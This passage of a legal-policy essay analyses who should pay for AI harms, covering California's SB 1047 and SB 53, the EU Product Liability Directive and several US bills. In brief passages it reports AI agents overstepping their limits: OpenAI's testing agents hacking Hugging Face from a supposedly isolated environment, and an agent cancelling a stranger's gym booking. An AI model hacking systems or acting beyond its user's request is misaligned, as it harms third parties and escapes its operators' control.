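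Two other clauses blocked ways of avoiding payment. The first voided any contract that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to its model. The second dealt with a company that put its model in a subsidiary with few assets. The court could hold the related companies jointly and severally liable if the company had unreasonably arranged its structure to avoid liability and this would stop the state from recovering what it was owed.

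Victims could still have sued under ordinary negligence law, which the bill expressly preserved. Choi notes that breaking a clear statutory rule, such as a traffic law, can by itself prove negligence. Proving such a violation would have helped victims less under SB 1047, because the bill's central rule was a duty to take reasonable care. The published protocols and audit reports would probably have been more useful to them as evidence.

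The bill would also have made clear that developers have a duty to guard against some crimes by their users. OpenAI now disputes that it had any such duty in the Florida State University case, although that shooting would almost certainly have been outside the bill's definition of critical harm. Choi saw the bill as a step towards judging the people who build AI by how carefully they work, but thought courts could hear negligence claims against them without it.

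### What changed in August 2024

The bill was tougher on developers in July. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, said the protocol then had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that safety testing was too new for such a standard. It asked the legislature to stop prescribing how companies should prevent catastrophes and instead hold them responsible for those they caused.

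Wiener accepted many of its proposals. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, so he naturally presents them as improvements.

| Before the amendments | Final text | What Wiener conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" | Developers had to take "reasonable care" | Developers would not have to vouch for the outcome |
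| The state could seek penalties when nobody had been hurt | Penalties required harm or an imminent threat | A missed test alone would not lead to a fine |
| A new Frontier Model Division would oversee developers | An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a board of nine | There would be no new regulatory agency |
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers signed ordinary statements of compliance | The bill would create no new criminal liability |
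| An agency could change the spending threshold for fine-tuning | The bill fixed it at $10 million | Smaller companies adapting a model could rely on their exemption |
| The bill did not spell out when a developer caused harm by an altered model | The developer's work had to cause or materially enable the harm | A developer would not pay for an attack its model did nothing to help |

The change from assurance to care mattered most for liability. A company can take every precaution that experts recommend and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe, because models behave in unexpected ways. The final text required the company to behave as a reasonable developer would. Calvin points out that this is the most common standard in tort law, so the amendment brought the bill closer to what a court might have decided under existing law.

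Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. The exception for public information now covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The developer could no longer use the excuse that a specialist might have been able to do the same without the model.

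Penalties that apply only after someone is hurt work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, which can cost far more than a developer can pay. The final bill therefore relied heavily on its remaining checks for preventing harm, including audits, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before harm occurred. These checks were among the parts of the bill that still worried Anthropic.

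### Regulating models or their misuse

In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology trade group NetChoice and its co-signers acknowledged the amendments but still argued that the bill's basic mistake was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng made the same argument by comparing AI models to electric motors. On this view, the law should punish someone who uses a general-purpose tool to attack the power grid and leave the tool's maker alone.

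Anthropic argued in its July letter that when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The dispute therefore depends partly on how well such training works against a determined attacker. Moonshot's decision to limit its model's hacking skills suggests that developers have some influence over misuse. If cheap fine-tuning could always restore what a developer had removed, the laptop comparison would fit open models better.

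Advocates of open-source AI worried about those models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold original developers liable for misuse they could not predict. She also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if somebody might later shut it down. The final bill's shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, which addressed her second concern for anyone running their own copy. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* links the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning to the same widespread fears.

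A weaker version of her first point holds. A developer did not have to predict every misuse, but it did have to test how other people's modifications might make its model dangerous, including modifications it would never see. For a very large open model, that could have been a good reason to delay or cancel publication. Whether this was a flaw in the bill depends on the model, because the bill was meant to stop developers from releasing parameters when doing so posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

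### OpenAI, Anthropic and the researchers

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, but the letter does not discuss liability. OpenAI argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the necessary experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It would leave subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

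Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since OpenAI did object in its letter to giving state officials power over safety protocols. But a preference for federal law is no reason to oppose developer liability, since Congress could have passed the same duty of care.

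On the same day in August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It described the bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It welcomed the bill's clarification of tort law, under which a company like Anthropic might share responsibility for foreseeable harm by others, depending on the quality of the company's protocols. It also warned that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act in time. It still objected to provisions including the identity checks on cloud customers, which it considered unnecessary because federal requirements already covered them.

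A company's support for a law that could make it liable is some evidence that the cost was bearable, at least for a large laboratory that already had a safety policy. It is weaker evidence about newcomers. Anthropic observed that the bill would affect large developers and mostly exempt smaller ones. Anthropic might also have benefited commercially from a rule that required competitors to copy its existing practices.

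Some researchers thought the bill did very little. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing system. They wrote on 7 August, before Wiener weakened the bill further. Their description is fair on the question of permission, because no official had to approve a model before training. Companies had to judge their own risks first, and the attorney general could challenge them later.

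### Buterin's reading of the bill

Buterin did not share the open-source advocates' alarm. He argued that the cost thresholds limited the bill to the most powerful models and that even Llama 3, Meta's leading open model at the time, was probably too small to be covered. Meta had trained the largest version with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the bill's computing threshold. The bill could still have applied to larger open models.

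His own objection was that the bill was fitted too closely to the technology of 2024, as DeepSeek's $6 million model soon showed. He added that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were moving costs from training to inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. A law that counts only training costs misses improvements that come from inference.

Under the bill, a state agency would have updated the threshold for computing operations every year from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, which the bill fixed and adjusted only for inflation. The text supports Buterin on this point, because the agency could not have made the bill cover a model that cost $6 million to train without new legislation, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

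His criticism applies much less to the bill's liability standard. "Reasonable care" does not refer to any particular technology, so a court can demand different precautions as models change. The legislature could have applied that standard to developers of every size and required audits and paperwork only for the most expensive models. That would have solved the overfitting problem but exposed the small open-source developers whom the threshold protected.

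### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom also objected to the threshold, though for different reasons. He said a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

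The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warns against holding back innovation. Newsom may have had unstated political reasons for the veto, but his message does not argue that users should pay instead of developers, or that liability would create gatekeepers or close off open models.

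The veto therefore gives little evidence about whether Buterin's approach is right. If legislators had followed Newsom's reasoning, they might have written rules for hospitals and power companies that use AI, which would have placed more of the burden on deployers and users. They might equally have extended the bill to smaller developers, including many that publish open models. The veto also left ordinary negligence law unchanged, so developers could still be sued.

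### Transparency laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to propose another approach, and Wiener used their work for a new bill, SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it in 2025. The law requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

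SB 53 dropped SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, along with the attorney general's power to seek damages for breaking it. A large developer can instead face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The penalty does not compensate victims, and for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, it is far smaller than the damages SB 1047 would have allowed.

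SB 53 is stricter in one respect. The final version of SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer for violating its own protocol only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a penalty for failing to follow a published framework even if nobody is hurt. The state can therefore penalize a company for skipping a test it had committed to run, but someone injured as a result still has to bring an ordinary negligence claim. The published framework may help that person, because a company that publicly promised to take a precaution would find it awkward to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

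New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. As she announced it, the act would let the state's attorney general seek penalties from large developers that failed to file reports or made false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties again punish violations of safety and reporting rules rather than compensate people for harm. The version the legislature had passed that June stated that it gave private individuals no new right to sue.

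### Did SB 813 keep its shield?

California returned to liability with SB 813, but this time to limit it. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill began as a plan for private organisations, designated by the attorney general, to audit developers and certify their models. According to BillTrack50, the original bill would have rewarded certification by having courts presume, in lawsuits over a certified model, that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

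This shield would have made negligence harder to prove, a burden that already falls on the victim. A jury might ordinarily be persuaded by one expert who thought the developer's tests were inadequate. Under the presumption, the victim would also have to explain why an approved organisation had certified the model, and a judge might be readier to end the case early. The shield would have been most troubling if developers could choose a lenient certifier.

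Newsom signed a much-altered SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers, deployers or operators to get an audit to do business in California. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Under AB 1405, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state from 2029, keep the reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest.

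The original shield has probably gone. Mondaq mentions only that, under one of the two laws, an audit can help mitigate legal liability for AI harms. A legal summary for businesses would probably mention a presumption in their favour, since that would be worth far more to them than favourable evidence. But "help mitigate" is vague, and developers will no doubt ask courts to give it as much weight as possible.

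If an audit counts only as evidence, it can help either side. A developer that passed a rigorous audit and followed its recommendations could more easily show that it took reasonable care, but a victim could use the audit against a developer that ignored a warning. That risk might lead a developer not to commission an audit, since the law does not require one. Newsom may not leave the system voluntary for long. On 18 September he issued an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

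## Where do current laws and bills put the burden?

California's new laws on advanced AI deal mainly with transparency and audits, and leave most injured people to sue for negligence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, requiring companies that sell AI systems to pay for some kinds of harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would put the burden on developers, users or both, but Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026.

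### Software as a product in the European Union

The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Each member country must write the rules into its own law by that date and, with few exceptions, may not make them stricter or looser. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted the rules by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. Products already on sale stay under the old law, although a substantial update can bring them under the new one. Because AI developers replace their models often, the new law should soon cover most of what they sell.

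The directive also settles the European dispute over whether software is a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as one however a company supplies it, including as a cloud service, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The victim must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts judging this can consider whether the product keeps learning after release and how it interacts with other devices.

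Liability starts with the manufacturer. The same liability applies to a company that sells somebody else's product under its own brand, and to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

If the tenant with brain damage lived in Europe, the start-up that fine-tuned and sold the maintenance agent would count as a manufacturer. The developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the tenant could then collect her whole loss from either company. The property manager only used the agent, so to hold the manager liable, she would need to prove under national law that the manager was careless.

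The directive's presumptions and disclosure orders would help her prove her case. Manufacturers could once escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but they can no longer do so if it came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control. A manufacturer also doesn't owe less because a hacker exploited a flaw in its software, whereas an American company in that position might argue that the hacker's crime was a superseding cause.

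A manufacturer avoids this liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. AI developers will probably use this defence often, because even experts cannot yet predict everything a new model will do.

### Harm the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property not used exclusively for work. They can also claim for the loss or corruption of data they did not use professionally. A victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm. The claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

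The directive does not cover money lost through an agent's mistake. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with the terms of the American bank JPMorgan, under which customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand in Europe will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. A family can claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but not if it sends €20,000 to the wrong account. A start-up cannot claim if an agent wipes its customer database. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI either, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market.

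Bad advice is a harder case because the directive does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the injured reader had no product-liability claim against the publisher, much as the American court had held in the mushroom case. A chatbot is software and therefore a product, but its output is largely information. European courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or only a false statement.

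### The exemption for open-source software

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. If a university group publishes a model this way and a start-up builds it into a medical assistant that it sells, the start-up may have to pay as the manufacturer when a defect in the model injures a patient, but the university group will not. If someone runs the university's model at home and injures a neighbour, there is no manufacturer to sue. European law then leaves the neighbour with a claim only against the user, whom Buterin would also hold liable first.

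It is less clear whether the exemption covers companies such as Moonshot, which gives away its models' parameters but also sells access to models it runs on its own computers. A court might well decide that publishing the parameters is part of that business. If so, the exemption would protect volunteers and universities but few of the developers that produce the most capable open models.

Victims lose little from the exemption when the publisher has no money to pay them. But the exemption depends on whether the publisher was acting commercially, not on how dangerous the model is, so a non-profit group could publish a model with alarming abilities and owe nothing under the directive. A victim could still try to prove negligence under national law. Choi objects to favouring open-source developers because they are generous, and that objection applies here.

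### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a provider or user had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that this caused what the system did. The directive would have applied to any damage that national law recognised, so it could have helped people who had lost money or suffered discrimination.

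The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, while it was trying to cut regulation. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains that this left national law to fill the gap. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament who is among those calling for new liability rules.

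The Parliament debated the subject in October 2026, and the centrist parties that support the Commission's president split over it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a Socialist leader called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered the development and testing of AI, which would include cases like the Hugging Face attack. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

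Kokalari's answer covers prevention better than compensation. Officials enforce the AI Act's safety duties with fines, but those fines do not compensate victims. Some parts of the Act are also not yet in force.

Britain has left the EU but may adopt rules similar to the EU's product directive. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's strict liability rules. It expects its final report in late 2027, so any legislation is at least a year away.

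### Immunity when professionals use AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025), a U.S. bill, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client. It was to take effect in December 2025 but did not become law.

To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and its specification, and tell professionals about its known limitations and failures. It could keep trade secrets out of these documents only if they had nothing to do with safety. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure, and would lose its immunity for any harm caused by missing that deadline. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct, but it would override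 state laws that let a client sue for ordinary carelessness.

Suppose a radiologist's AI tool misses a tumour and the patient suffers a $3 million loss. If the radiologist was careless to rely on the tool, the patient can sue, but if the radiologist has $1 million of insurance and no other assets, $2 million will go unpaid. If the radiologist took reasonable care, the patient gets nothing. In both cases, a developer that published the required documents and was not reckless owes nothing, even if it carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed the fault.

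Professionals are a promising group of users for Lummis's experiment because they are easy to identify, often have insurance and can judge a tool in their own field better than most customers can. Hay and Spier's model supports holding users alone liable when they can pay for all the harm. But their result assumes strict liability, while professionals normally have to pay only if they were careless. Another weakness is that under the 30-day rule, a developer that never looks for new failures will have fewer to disclose.

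### The AI LEAD Act starts with the developer

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* proposes nearly the reverse. The Senate bill, also not law, would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product. Liability for an unreasonably dangerous product would be strict. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that even "all possible care" would be no defence, and that the only exception is for harm caused by someone substantially modifying the system.

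A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would dismiss the deployer from the case, unless the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then have to pay in the developer's place and try to recover the money afterward. This is the reverse of residual developer liability, under which the developer covers for a missing deployer.

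This would most affect those who run foreign open-weight models. If a small company runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own computers and the model injures someone, an American court may be unable to make Moonshot pay. The small company might then be liable as if it had built the model, even though it neither trained nor altered the model. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers, but they might still have no assets there.

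Durbin and Hawley's bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability and let states pass stronger protections. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn shares much of that structure. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would cover financial loss and damage to reputation as well as injury. It would also make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm.

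### Four meanings of "deployer"

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI product, even for personal purposes, so its rule for deployers is mostly a rule for users. Under that definition, Andrew would have been a deployer when his agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, and Anthropic would have been both a deployer and the developer.

In the EU's AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A travel agency that uses an AI agent to compare hotel prices is therefore a deployer, but Andrew is not. Colorado's discrimination law covers businesses that use AI to make or influence important decisions about people. Buterin uses "deployer" to mean a business that offers a model to others, which might exclude all of these users.

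Two legislators can both support "deployer liability" but disagree about who should pay. If a hospital uses a chatbot that a technology company hosts, one legislator may use "deployer" to mean the hospital and the other may use it to mean the company.

### Reckless users and careless developers

Hawley has since proposed a different rule for agents that hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that on 30 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, he called for holding companies liable if they design agents recklessly and users liable if they deploy them recklessly. The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

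The bill would extend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk, it would cover an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either one.

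This would deal with much of the problem of intent in the Hugging Face case, because a court would not need to find that anyone at OpenAI had decided to break in. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it knew they could, and the dispute would be about whether its isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard. A travel agency with no reason to expect an attack would have a good defence. Its defence would be weaker if it had ignored a warning and let the agent keep running.

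With open models, whose safeguards users can remove, a court might look only at what the developer did before release, as it would under ordinary negligence law. Speakers at a congressional panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) said liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

Companies are using contracts to shift the burden towards users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured third party could still sue the provider, but if the terms also require the customer to reimburse the provider, a solvent customer bears the loss. The AI LEAD Act might void the clause as an unreasonable limit on liability.

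### Trahan's draft for third parties

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to a press release republished by Targeted News Service, the draft would hold developers accountable for harm that their agents cause. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would help people like the stranger at the head of the gym's waiting list.

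How much it would help depends on the standard of liability. Strict liability would threaten open-weight developers far more than a duty of reasonable care would. On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The White House and crimes by third parties

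The Trump White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, recommends to Congress that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework has no legal force.

The recommendation is narrower than general immunity. It applies to state law, so Congress could still make developers liable. It also covers only unlawful acts by third parties, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into a computer when its user asked for hotel prices. The White House also recommends letting states keep enforcing general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, against AI developers and users.

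It is unclear whether "penalize" includes ordinary damages. Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, could argue that compensation for negligence is not a penalty and that negligence is a general law. OpenAI could reply that making it pay for a gunman's crime has the same effect as a fine. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the recommendation's reach unclear, while *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, from the law firm Proskauer, calls it "something like a liability shield" and compares it with Section 230. In its recommendations on children, the White House also advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

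### Congress after the November elections

Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, is also the main dispute over the FRONTIER Act. Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House bill in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would restrict the rules states can make for developers, but it does not assign liability for AI harms.

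Trahan and Obernolte have narrowed that restriction over time. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses an earlier draft, which would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone general state law and rules for deployers and users, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Negligence and product liability are general law, so victims could probably still bring those claims.

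On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would change the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

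The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027, when all unfinished bills expire and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would still need at least four Republicans. Some might join, given Hawley's work with Durbin and Murphy. But Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

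States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Industry groups are still asking for one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, the head of the trade group CCIA warned that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A Utah Republican on the same panel said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposed broad pre-emption.

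### Which option comes closest to Buterin's?

The table compares the main options. The FRONTIER Act is not in it because it would not decide who pays.

| Option and status | Who pays | For what harm | Standard | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (adopted; for products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers, including those who substantially modify a product and sell it | Injury, and damage to private property and data | Strict liability for defects | Exempt if non-commercial; a company that builds one into its product may pay |
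| RISE Act (bill, not law) | The professional; the developer only if reckless or if it fails the conditions | Errors in professional services | Existing rules for professionals, usually negligence | Same conditions for immunity as other models |
| AI LEAD Act (bill, not law) | The developer; a deployer, including an ordinary user, if the developer cannot pay or is out of reach | Harm to individuals and businesses | Product liability, partly strict | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
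| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill, not law) | Operators and developers | Damage and loss from hacking | Recklessness for operators; reasonable safeguards for developers | No exemption reported |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | The developer | Harm by AI agents to third parties | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House framework (recommendation) | The third party who broke the law; states could not penalize the developer | Unlawful conduct by third parties | Existing law | No distinction |

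The RISE Act comes closest to Buterin's first choice because it is the only one that makes a user pay but not a merely careless developer. But it covers only professionals, and it leaves out the second part of his proposal, that someone with resources should have a reason to take care when the user cannot pay. The AI Agent Accountability Act reaches both users and developers but does not make users pay first. Parts of the European directive resemble his tax on control, because companies that control updates stay responsible for them while volunteers who give their software away owe nothing.

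The sponsors all justified their proposals mainly on grounds other than the danger of concentrated power. The RISE Act's findings are about legal uncertainty, innovation and transparency. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin defended the AI LEAD Act as a way to protect children and consumers. The White House wants to avoid a patchwork of state laws and keep America ahead in AI. Even the European exemption for open-source software is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research.

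Hawley comes closest to a decentralist argument. At the September hearing, he objected to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own regulations, saying "no to them colluding any further". But he thinks developers will behave better if they have to pay for what their agents do, while Buterin fears the same liability would give developers a reason to tighten their control over everyone else.
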